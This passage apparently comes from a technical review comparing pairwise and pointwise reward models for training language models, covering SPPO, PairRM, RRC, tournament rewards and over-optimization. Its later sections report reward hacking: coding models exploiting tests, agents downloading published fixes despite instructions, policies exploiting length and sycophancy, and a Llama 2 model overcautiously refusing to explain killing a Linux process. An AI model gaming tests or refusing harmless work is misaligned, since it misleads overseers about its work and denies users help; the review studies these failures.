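Training improved both systems about twice as much as selection did, and the trained policy needs to generate only one response per prompt. Selection still helped after training, but less than before in both systems. Shen and colleagues suggest that a better generator produces better candidates, which are harder for the ranker to tell apart.

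Training doesn't always beat selection. JGR's initial ranker was not an especially good selector. Separately trained rankers from other research groups raised BART's average to as much as 38.12 through selection alone, slightly more than JGR achieved through training alone.

SPPO also shows how many judgments a training run can use. Five responses per prompt form ten pairs, so 60,000 prompts give 600,000 pairs. Judging each pair once would cost $300,000 at the $0.50 per human label that Liu and colleagues suggest for planning, and would have taken their annotators about four to six years.

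### When two responses mean the same thing

PairRM's win rates can be far too confident, but SPPO treats them as accurate targets. *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that PairRM often strongly favored one of two responses that were almost identical in meaning. SPPO then makes one response much more likely and the other much less likely, although they differ little.

S-SPPO reduces the size of these updates. A small text-embedding model, with about 23 million parameters, measures the similarity *S* of the chosen winner and loser, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for texts with the same meaning. The corrected win rate is

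$$P_c = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-S)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose PairRM gives a response a win rate of 95%, but the response's similarity to the losing response is 0.9. The corrected win rate is 54.5%, so the update is a tenth as strong.

The correction can't reverse PairRM's ranking of two responses. If the embedding model misses an important difference between them, such as a minus sign in a calculation, the policy only learns less from that pair. S-SPPO scored slightly higher than SPPO on grade-school mathematics for both starting models.

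S-SPPO also penalizes the policy when its internal representations of the two responses are too similar. Chen, Zhu and colleagues added this penalty because moving many targets toward 50% could make the policy worse at distinguishing responses.

They used the same starting models, prompts and ranker as Wu and colleagues, and reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two versions of the judge.

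| Policy after three rounds | Judge used by Wu and colleagues | Alternative judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, SPPO | 28.53% | 34.90% |
| Mistral 7B, S-SPPO | 30.84% | 36.13% |
| Llama 3 8B, SPPO | 38.77% | 44.79% |
| Llama 3 8B, S-SPPO | 40.95% | 47.46% |

With the same judge, S-SPPO scores 1.2 to 2.7 points higher than SPPO. That gain is small for 805 prompts, though it appears with both models and both judges. S-SPPO's headline result of 47.46% is almost nine points above SPPO's 38.77%, but about six of those points come from the change of judge. S-SPPO also avoided the slight decline that SPPO showed on two other chat benchmarks over its three rounds with Llama.

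In tests with Llama and the alternative judge, correcting the win rates contributed more to the gain than penalizing similar representations. The correction alone raised SPPO's result from 44.79% to 46.16%, while the penalty alone raised it to 45.20%.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a better reward model would be less overconfident, but argue that a small ranker is still worth correcting. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of responses, so a very large judge would take too much compute. With PairRM, a full round on Llama took about 66 minutes on eight GPUs, including 49 minutes to generate and compare responses.

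### How much of PairRM comes from people?

PairRM is about the same size as Cappy, but SPPO's results with it are mostly not evidence for cheap automatic labels. The model card, LLM-Blender's *PairRM* (2023), lists six training datasets, four of which consist of human judgments: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, its comparisons of answers that draw on web searches, Anthropic's dialogues, and votes from Chatbot Arena.

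PairRM's training data consists mostly, but not entirely, of human comparisons. LLM-Blender describes all six datasets as human-preference data, but one consists of synthetic instructions, and another, UltraFeedback, is labeled with AI feedback, as its paper's title states. The card doesn't give the share from each dataset.

UltraFeedback also supplied the prompts for SPPO and S-SPPO, so PairRM had probably trained on many of them with different responses. This may have made its judgments more reliable than they would be on unfamiliar prompts.

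PairRM learned from four of the same datasets as the OpenAssistant reward model that Tan and colleagues compared with Cappy, so the source of its labels is closer to that reward model's than to Cappy's. PairRM is small, but it comes close to GPT-4 in agreement with human preferences. LLM-Blender attributes this to PairRM reading both responses together and to the large amount of high-quality human annotation it learned from.

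Jiang and colleagues trained its predecessor, PairRanker, on automatic labels, so a small ranker can learn from either kind.

| Ranker | Parameters | Main source of labels | Role in these experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cappy | Up to 360 million | Automatic | Selection |
| JGR's ranker | About 360 million | Automatic | Selection and training |
| PairRanker | Not compared here | Automatic | Selection |
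| PairRM | 0.4 billion | Human | Selection and training |

Claims that SPPO needs no human labels are accurate only for the new training rounds. In their abstract, Chen, Zhu and colleagues correctly say that S-SPPO uses no "additional" human-annotated preferences. In their conclusion, they omit "additional" and say the method works "without relying on human-annotated data", but every win rate it uses comes from PairRM, which was trained on human preferences.

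A ranker's size affects how much compute it needs, which matters when a training run requires 600,000 comparisons. The source of its labels affects which prompts it can judge and how easily a developer can update it. JGR can keep retraining its ranker on the generator's latest responses, but only for prompts with reference answers. PairRM can judge open-ended requests without references, but it stayed the same through the three rounds of SPPO, and updating it with the same kind of labels would have required more human comparisons.

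## Is it better to compare responses or to score them one at a time?

PairRM compares two responses at once, while JGR's ranker scores each response separately. The two were also trained on different labels, so their results don't show which approach is better. A fairer test would train both kinds of model on the same labels.

### The same human comparisons, two forms of judge

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues at Google ran an early test of this kind in *SLiC-HF* (2023). They trained two versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on 64,000 human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit summaries.

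- The pointwise reward model read a post and one summary. It learned to write "Good" if the summary had won its comparison and "Bad" if it had lost, and its score was the probability of "Good".
- The pairwise ranking model read a post and both summaries, and learned to write "A" or "B" for the better one.

On held-out comparisons, the pairwise model matched human preferences 73.23% of the time and the pointwise model 71.34%. The training format may account for some of that gap. The pointwise label "good" means only that a summary was preferred to one other summary, so a mediocre summary paired with a terrible one gets the same label as an excellent summary. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this problem because it trains only the difference between two scores.

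Zhao and colleagues then used each judge to train a policy with 770 million parameters. The policy wrote eight summaries of each post. The pairwise judge ran a knockout tournament among them, which takes seven comparisons, and each comparison gave a winner *y⁺* and a loser *y⁻* for training. The pointwise judge scored all eight, and the researchers drew pairs from the scored summaries. The policy π then minimized

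$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi(y^+\mid x) + \log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}\mid x)$$

The first term falls to zero once the winner's log-probability exceeds the loser's by δ. The second, weighted by λ, trains the policy to keep imitating a target summary. Only the order of the two summaries' scores matters here, not the size of the gap between them.

People compared each policy's summaries with those of Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter RLHF policy. They preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge 66% of the time and the one trained with the pointwise judge 56% of the time, though the 56% result was not statistically significant. Both policies wrote somewhat longer summaries than the RLHF policy, and controlling for length removed most of their advantage. The human evaluation didn't compare the two policies directly with each other.

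The paper's automatic win rates also favor the policy trained with the pairwise judge, which won 86% of comparisons against human-written summaries, while the other policy won 82%. But the same judge decided those comparisons, so the results are biased toward the policy trained on its judgments.

Nie and colleagues' comparison for Meta's chat characters is better matched because their pointwise model used the Bradley-Terry loss. Three annotators judged each pair, and the table shows how often each model picked the better response on test pairs where all three agreed.

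| Labels used for training | Pointwise | Pairwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 66.8% | 67.1% |
| Only pairs with unanimous labels | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| All labels, including conflicting ones | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% |

The pairwise model was ahead by 1.5 to 2 points with each set of labels, while the choice of labels changed the score by less than a point. Training seemed to help very little when the test set used a single annotator's label for each pair. Those labels were so noisy that the best model scored only 61.5%, against 59% before training.

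The advantage also appears with images. *ReinDriveGen* (2026) trained both kinds of judge on pictures of vehicles, starting from the same image model. The pairwise judge predicted preferences with 95% accuracy, compared with 91% for the judge that scored images one at a time. Judging both candidates together seems to help, but by a few percentage points at most in these tests.

### Comparing only during training

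A developer who has numerical ratings can train on differences between responses and still end up with a model that scores them one at a time. Lee and colleagues studied when this helps. If *f* is the model's score and *r* the observed rating, the pointwise loss for a response *a* and the pairwise loss for two responses *a* and *b* are

$$\big(f(x,a)-r_a\big)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \big((f(x,a)-f(x,b))-(r_a-r_b)\big)^2$$

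Suppose raters give two responses to an easy prompt 9 and 7, and two responses to a hard prompt 4 and 2. With a pointwise loss, the model has to fit the five-point difference between the prompts as well as the two-point difference within each, while a pairwise loss only requires it to fit the difference within each prompt. If the model can't represent the effect of the prompt, the pointwise loss may distort its scores for the responses. The pairwise loss removes that source of bias.

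But differences between ratings can be harder to learn from than the ratings themselves. If two ratings have independent errors of equal variance, the error in their difference has twice that variance. Two responses to the same prompt may also differ little in the features the model uses. Lee and colleagues proved that neither loss is always better for linear models. The pairwise loss has less bias when prompts affect the ratings in ways the model can't represent, but it can have more variance.

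The experiments they review also had mixed results. Training on pairs helped with mathematical reasoning and with judging speech quality, but in Atari games neither kind of training consistently did better.

### Why a generative judge's probabilities make poor rewards

Wang and colleagues developed RRC because the probabilities that a generative judge supplies as rewards often collapse when it reasons before choosing. By the time the judge reaches its verdict, the reasoning has often settled it, so the probability of the final word is close to 0 or 1. They measured this in a related judge that reasons about a single response before rating it:

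| Probability of a positive verdict | Share of responses |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.1 | 42.3% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 11.7% |
| Above 0.9 | 46.0% |

The probability also reflects the judge's confidence, which can be high even when the difference in quality is small. Asking for a verdict without reasoning reduces the collapse but usually makes the judge less accurate.

### How RRC turns rankings into rewards

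RRC ignores the probabilities and counts wins. In its first version, training on one prompt works like this:

1. The policy writes eight responses.
2. The judge compares every pair, with the two responses placed in random order.
3. If the developer can afford it, the judge repeats each comparison eight times and the majority verdict counts.
4. The verdicts give a ranking, and each response's reward is 0.1 times the number of responses ranked below it.
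5. GRPO uses these rewards to update the policy.

The second version compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses, called anchors. The reward is 0.1 times the number of anchors the response beats. A separate reference policy writes the anchors before training. If the anchors came from the policy being trained, they would improve during training, and the same response would earn a lower reward later.

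Comparisons within a group can contradict each other. Suppose the judge compares each pair of three responses eight times and prefers A to B by 7 votes to 1, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each response wins one pairing, so counting wins would give all three the same reward, and GRPO would get no training signal from them.

RRC repairs such cycles with a method based on the Kemeny rule, which chooses the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 of the 24 votes, and every other order contradicts at least 10. A, B and C then get rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Checking every order is slow for larger groups (eight responses have 40,320 possible orders), so RRC instead accepts the most lopsided verdicts first and drops any that would complete a cycle. This repair added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 with an 8-billion-parameter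 one.

Wang and colleagues argue that win counts reflect how much better one response is than another, but this is doubtful for the version that ranks responses within a group. A complete ranking of eight responses always gives win counts of 7 down to 0, which GRPO always turns into the same eight advantages, from +1.53 to −1.53. The best response therefore gets the same advantage whether it is far better than the second-best or barely better. Comparing responses with anchors can give more information, because one response might beat eight anchors, another seven and a third only one.

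### What RRC achieved

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with judges of the same size, which had learned from the 40,500 human comparisons in HelpSteer3. The policy reasoned before answering and won 27.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminative reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
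| Generative judge's probabilities | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| Wins within the group, eight votes | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

The first two rows don't isolate the difference between discriminative and generative judges. Both learned from the same preferences, but the generative judge also learned from the annotators' written explanations. The gain from 35.8% to 39.4% is easier to interpret because it comes from using the same kind of generative judge differently, without extra votes.

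Extra computation doesn't explain the gain either. In a test with 3-billion-parameter judges, Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many judge calls as RRC. It reached 32.8% with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities. RRC reached 36.4% with wins within the group and 35.8% with anchors.

AlpacaEval 2 also compares pairs of responses, so it could favor a policy that trained on comparisons. But on WildBench, where a language model scores each response separately, the policy's score rose from 48.3 with probabilities to 59.8 with anchors and eight votes. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 41.2% to 48.6%. On AlpacaEval 2, a policy that answered without reasoning first improved less, from 32.3% to 34.8%.

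### The price of comparison

The number of judge calls depends on which comparisons the developer makes. Here *m* is the number of responses to a prompt and *n* is the number of anchors.

| Method | Judge calls | With 8 responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score each response alone | *m* | 8 |
| Compare every pair once | *m*(*m* − 1)/2 | 28 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | *m*(*m* − 1) | 56 |
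| Compare each response with *n* anchors | *mn* | 64 with 8 anchors |
| Run one knockout tournament | *m* − 1 | 7 |

Wang and colleagues describe the work of comparing every pair as growing like *m* log *m*, but their formula, *m*(*m* − 1)/2, grows with the square of *m*. A sorting algorithm could achieve *m* log *m* growth by skipping comparisons whose results seem to follow from earlier ones, such as A against C when A beats B and B beats C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that this is unsafe because preferences can form cycles, in which C beats A.

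They also present anchors as requiring less computation. For eight responses, however, anchors need fewer calls than comparing every pair only if there are three anchors or fewer. The main experiments use eight anchors, which takes 512 calls per prompt with eight votes per comparison, compared with 224 for all pairs. Training with anchors was still faster, so something other than the number of calls must explain the difference in time.

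Each comparison also takes longer than scoring one response, because the judge has to read two. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write long research reports, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Comparing all pairs took 3.5 times as many calls to the judge as scoring reports separately, but the training run took 7.7 times as long (89 hours compared with 11.5).

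Their alternative, which takes less compute, repeats a knockout tournament several times with new random pairings. A report gets a point for every match it wins, and its reward is its total rescaled so that the lowest total in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The methods differed only in how they converted judgments into rewards.

| Reward | Calls per prompt | Score after one pass | Score after two passes |
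| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate scores, best of five methods | 8 | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparing reports worked clearly better than scoring them separately after one pass through the training data. After two passes, GDPO, the best method that scored reports separately, performed as well as comparing all pairs. GDPO normalizes the scores for each quality criterion separately before combining them. The tournament results are too erratic to show how many tournaments are best. Yang and colleagues ran most settings only once, and the Qwen model that supplied the rewards also graded the final reports.

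Another weakness of a single knockout is that the two best responses may meet in the first round. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, reduce this risk by seeding the tournament. They compare every response with one that the policy wrote by always choosing its most probable next word. The results determine the seeds, and the highest seed then plays the lowest. A group of eight takes seven comparisons for the seeding and seven for the tournament. Each comparison is made in both orders, which brings the total to 28 calls. They report that the resulting rewards were nearly as accurate as those from comparing every pair.

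They turned to comparisons because separate scores stopped being informative as the policy improved. The responses in a group became similar, and the judge might score all of them between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. GRPO then magnified this noise by dividing by the standard deviation.

Comparing each response with a fixed one can fail too. *QUEST* (2026) describes problems with both methods in training a research agent. With separate scores, about half of the reports got nearly full marks. The researchers then had the judge compare each report with one from a stronger model, but the agent's reports lost nearly every time and almost all the rewards fell to zero. The fixed response therefore has to be close in quality to the policy's own responses, which is harder to arrange when the policy keeps improving.

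### Order effects and close calls

Running each comparison in both orders doubles the number of judge calls, and the two verdicts may disagree. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) limits the number of calls by splitting the group of responses into random pairs. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and training drops the pair if the verdicts conflict. Eight responses therefore need only eight calls, the same as scoring them separately. But the results depend partly on the random pairing, so a good response can lose to the best one in the group while a bad response beats the worst.

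A judge that has to choose a winner may also report a difference where there is none. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's separate scores for two sets of responses differed by an average of 0.19 on a ten-point scale, which wasn't statistically significant. When it had to choose between them, it still picked winners, but for many questions its choice changed when it was asked again.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that such inconsistency is often less serious than it looks, because most of it comes from close pairs, which tend to matter least for the overall ranking. This also holds for selecting a response, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal responses does little harm. The argument applies less well to training on win counts, because a ranking puts one of two equally good responses above the other, and the policy learns to prefer it. Repeated votes don't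 fix this when the judge consistently favors something irrelevant, such as length.

### When preferences go in circles

RRC treats a cycle as a mistake by the judge, but a group of people can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses as follows:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
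| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of single scores can represent this, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. A judge that reads pairs can learn all three preferences, but it needs to read every pair.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a model that represents cycles while reading each response only once. Their general preference model gives each response a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, response *i* gets two numbers, *a_i* and *b_i*, and the strength of the preference for *i* over *j* is

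$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j, \qquad P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma\big(s(i\succ j)\big)$$

If *b* is 1 for every response, this becomes *a_i* − *a_j*, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. To represent the cycle above, the model can place the three responses at equal distances around a circle:

| Response | *a* | *b* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.50 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.50 | −0.87 |

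The formula then gives a strength of 0.87 for A over B, B over C, and C over A, so each of these preferences has a probability of about 70%. Swapping the two responses only reverses the sign of the result, so this model has no order effect.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the general preference model on four datasets they had built to contain cycles among qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It got 100% of the test pairs right, while a Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63%. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if the pairs are equally common, no Bradley-Terry model could exceed 67%. The test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs. The result is good evidence that the general preference model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often real preferences contain them.

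On ordinary preferences, the general preference model's advantage over Bradley-Terry was larger when both started from a smaller language model. With the same 80,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter starting model, the general preference model's best average on RewardBench was 82.3%, against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, the averages were 91.9% and 90.6%.

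Zhang, Zhang and colleagues then used both kinds of model to train policies with SPPO, which can work directly with win rates, and with a similar method of their own. They reported results for each method with two sizes of judge after each of three rounds, giving 12 comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. Policies trained with the general preference model had a higher raw win rate in all 12, but they wrote longer responses. After correction for length, policies trained with Bradley-Terry were ahead in 10 of the 12. For example, after three rounds of SPPO with the larger judges, the corrected win rates were 39.5% for the general preference model and 42.6% for Bradley-Terry. These results provide little evidence that representing cycles produces better policies.

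### Scores for training, comparisons as a check

A developer can train a reward model on comparisons and still train the policy on separate scores. *Think Before You Score* (2026) does this for image generation. Learning from pairs helps the reward model detect differences in quality. Scoring images separately keeps the computation proportional to the number of images and avoids the contradictory rewards that can arise when a pair is compared in a different order.

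Nie and colleagues also trained Meta's chat characters on pointwise scores, even though their pairwise model was more accurate. They used the pairwise model only in evaluation, as a second check in case the policy had learned to exploit the pointwise model's mistakes.

Nie and colleagues compared GRPO with an online version of DPO in a test on real users, starting from the same model and data. Their measure of how many users engaged with the characters was 1.52% higher with GRPO. They think this is because GRPO learns from the scores of all the responses, while DPO only learns which response in a pair is better.

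Nie and colleagues also had a failure that shows why more than one check is useful. The twelfth version of their chat model beat the previous version in 70.7% of a reward model's comparisons based on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In comparisons based on internal conversations, it won only 43.7%. When Meta released it to a sample of users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning and tries to keep both below 65%. The two win rates came from different conversations, so the failure doesn't show that a pairwise model would have caught the problem.

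## How does each fail when a model is optimized against it?

A policy's score can keep rising after its responses stop improving. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking. It can happen with any imperfect score, because optimization favors responses that score higher than they should as well as responses that are good.

A scorer can fail by mispredicting the labels it was trained to predict, for example by giving a high score to a summary that has little overlap with the reference. It can also fail because a label can be a poor measure of quality, as when a bad summary overlaps heavily with the reference. More labels of the same kind improve the scorer's predictions but don't correct errors in the labels.

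### Why selecting from a few samples does less harm

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the problem using a language model that can give only three answers. It gives the good answer 49% of the time, the mediocre one 49% and the bad one 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The score gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. Suppose that feature is a confident tone and only the bad answer has it. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the bad answer ranks first. The table shows the results of best-of-N selection with these scores.

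| Samples | Chance of selecting the bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The score rises at every step, but true quality peaks at four samples. Selection among N samples can make a response at most N times as likely as it was before, so an error that the policy rarely triggers stays rare when N is small.

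Training has no such limit. Under the RLHF objective described earlier, the ideal policy gives the bad answer 9% of the time when the penalty strength β is 0.1, and 86% of the time when β is 0.02. Real training also gradually moves the policy toward new kinds of response, so it can find errors that the starting model would not trigger in any practical number of samples.

### The scaling curves

Measuring over-optimization takes many human judgments, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each small reward model and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

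True quality first rose and then fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain *R* in true quality:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods, and a larger *b* means that over-optimization sets in sooner. The formulas imply that best-of-N peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and loses its entire gain at twice that distance, while reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1) and loses its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

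Best-of-N stays close to the starting policy because its KL divergence is only log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 10 for 60,000. For a given divergence, it both improves and over-optimizes faster than reinforcement learning. But Gao and colleagues found that the two methods were much more alike when compared at the same reward-model score, and that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier found that human judges rated best-of-N and PPO policies similarly when their average reward was the same. So a given increase in score seems about equally trustworthy with either method, and training is riskier mainly because it can raise the score much further.

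Policies over-optimized less against larger reward models. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but it over-optimized by about the same amount as a smaller one.

These experiments treat the gold model's judgment as correct, so they measure only how well a reward model predicts the gold model's labels. They don't show errors in human judgment, such as a preference for longer answers that are no better.

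### What later work has changed

Training without a separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. Correcting for length changed the results but didn't prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

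Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, the largest achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

The formula comes from a simplified model that assumes response quality is normally distributed. To test it, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For the smallest of the trained models, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, while log *M* alone explained 99.0% and growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57.1%.

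This weakens the case for relying on large numbers of cheap labels. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, which raises the limit by only about 41%, even if the extra labels are as good as the first ones. The formula also implies that drifting much further than log *M* brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. However, Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-N and an idealized reweighting of sampled responses, leaving policy training and human labels to future work.

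The evidence on noisy labels is mixed. The same trend held when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. But *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that best-of-N over-optimized more when a random 25% of labels were wrong, and also when there was less training data. In some cases true quality fell as soon as selection began. The results may differ because the noise in Aouad and colleagues' labels mostly affected close pairs, where a mistake matters less, while random noise is as likely to reverse an obvious choice as a close one.

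Real preference data may be at least this noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's human comparisons are noise. This seems high, since the simple calculation given earlier puts the share of wrong labels at about a quarter. The estimate is close to the 37% of pairs on which two annotators disagree.

### What each kind of label rewards by mistake

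Text-overlap labels such as Rouge-L reward wording close to the reference. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), people judged only 39% of the news summaries that Rouge-L marked as good to be good. Optimization makes this worse. When Stiennon and colleagues selected from up to 2,048 summaries, choosing by ROUGE gave much worse summaries than choosing by reward models trained on human comparisons, and quality began to decline with far fewer candidates.

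According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), training directly on overlap metrics similarly led to text that scored well but wasn't fluent, because a model could include the relevant words without putting them into good sentences. Metrics that compare meaning greatly reduced the problem. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) trained translation models on one such metric, BLEURT. Human judges found that the translations left out less of the meaning, even when their BLEU scores had fallen.

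Test-based labels reward passing the tests by any means. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained language models in an environment where they could cheat, then measured how often they exploited the tests on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems. For one 7-billion-parameter coding model, the rate rose from 4% to 41%. The models were trained to imitate synthetic examples before reinforcement learning, so the reward doesn't account for the whole increase. Another model's rate rose from 3% after the imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning.

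The same thing happens in ordinary development. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes coding agents that were supposed to repair software but instead downloaded the published fix, which passes every test. The developers prepared the environments to prevent leaks, told the agents not to retrieve existing solutions, and audited them throughout training. In these examples the tests supplied the reward directly. A scorer trained on test results, such as CodeRanker, would have the same gaps as the tests, plus errors of its own.

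Human comparisons reward what appeals to the annotator. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives length and sycophantic phrasing as the main examples. Confidence is rewarded less consistently. An annotator who can't check an answer may prefer the one that sounds sure, but Lambert and Calandra list self-doubt and hedging among the signs of over-optimization in ChatGPT. They also mention a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, presumably because its training had rewarded caution too broadly.

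### Training toward PairRM's preferences

The SPPO experiments by Wu and colleagues measured an example of length bias in PairRM, the small ranker trained mostly on human comparisons. They also trained Mistral 7B for three rounds with DPO and IPO, a DPO variant whose loss aims for a fixed gap between the winner and the loser. PairRM chose the training pairs for all three methods. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, accuracy on grade-school mathematics, average score on six benchmarks with known answers, and average length of the AlpacaEval responses in characters.

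| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Mathematics | Six benchmarks | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 17.11% | 41.93% | 65.74% | 1,676 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 40.33% | 65.62% | 1,723 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 32.30% | 64.52% | 2,189 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 43.75% | 66.52% | 1,693 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 37.45% | 64.72% | 2,760 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 43.82% | 66.67% | 1,855 |
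| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 42.68% | 66.40% | 2,163 |

Mathematics and chat results both got clearly worse between the first and third rounds of DPO and IPO. But PairRM ranked each round of DPO, IPO and SPPO above the one before it, and ranked the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy. Wu and colleagues think that IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias toward long responses.

That explains the chat results better than the losses in mathematics. Wu and colleagues suggest those losses may have come from training on general requests, which can make a model worse at other skills even if the ranker is accurate. They also used PairRM's judgments on held-out prompts to choose the training settings, which would favor settings that exploit PairRM's biases.

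Wu and colleagues argue that SPPO didn't over-optimize, because using PairRM to choose among 16 responses from the final policy still raised its win rate by 3.6 points. This is reasonable evidence for chat, but the test can miss losses on other tasks. Selection also added 3.6 points for Snorkel, the earlier DPO model, even though its mathematics score had fallen to 36.77%. SPPO's average on the six benchmarks fell slightly between the second and third rounds with Mistral, but rose every round with Llama.

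### Retraining the scorer on new responses

The most direct remedy is to label the policy's latest responses and retrain the scorer on them. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that retraining adds *bd* log *k* to the true quality if *k* rounds split the total distance *d* equally and the constants stay the same. At the distance where true quality peaks with a single round, four rounds would more than double the gain.

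*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF on a small policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model to simulate the human labelers. With only one round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and ended up below the starting policy's. Best-of-N would need about *e*²⁰¹ samples to reach that divergence. Retraining the reward model prevented the collapse, but improvements leveled off after three rounds and some over-optimization remained.

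Combining the labels from every round worked best. Using only the newest labels also prevented the collapse, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was safest. When Wolf and colleagues continued from a policy that had already over-optimized, better reward models often couldn't repair it.

Retraining the scorer is much easier with automatic labels than with human comparisons, as JGR's regular ranker updates showed. But retraining on Rouge-L labels only makes a scorer better at predicting Rouge-L. If the policy has learned to copy the typical wording of references, the new labels will still reward it. New human comparisons can correct more, since people may notice a trick once the policy overuses it, but these comparisons won't correct a bias the annotators share.

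AI labels are also cheap enough to collect in every round, but they keep repeating the labeling model's biases.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the average or the minimum. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this for RLHF. It is meant to help when one reward model scores a response too high but the others don't.

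*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimization in both training and selection. They worked better when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some reward hacks still succeeded because every reward model in the ensemble made the same mistake.

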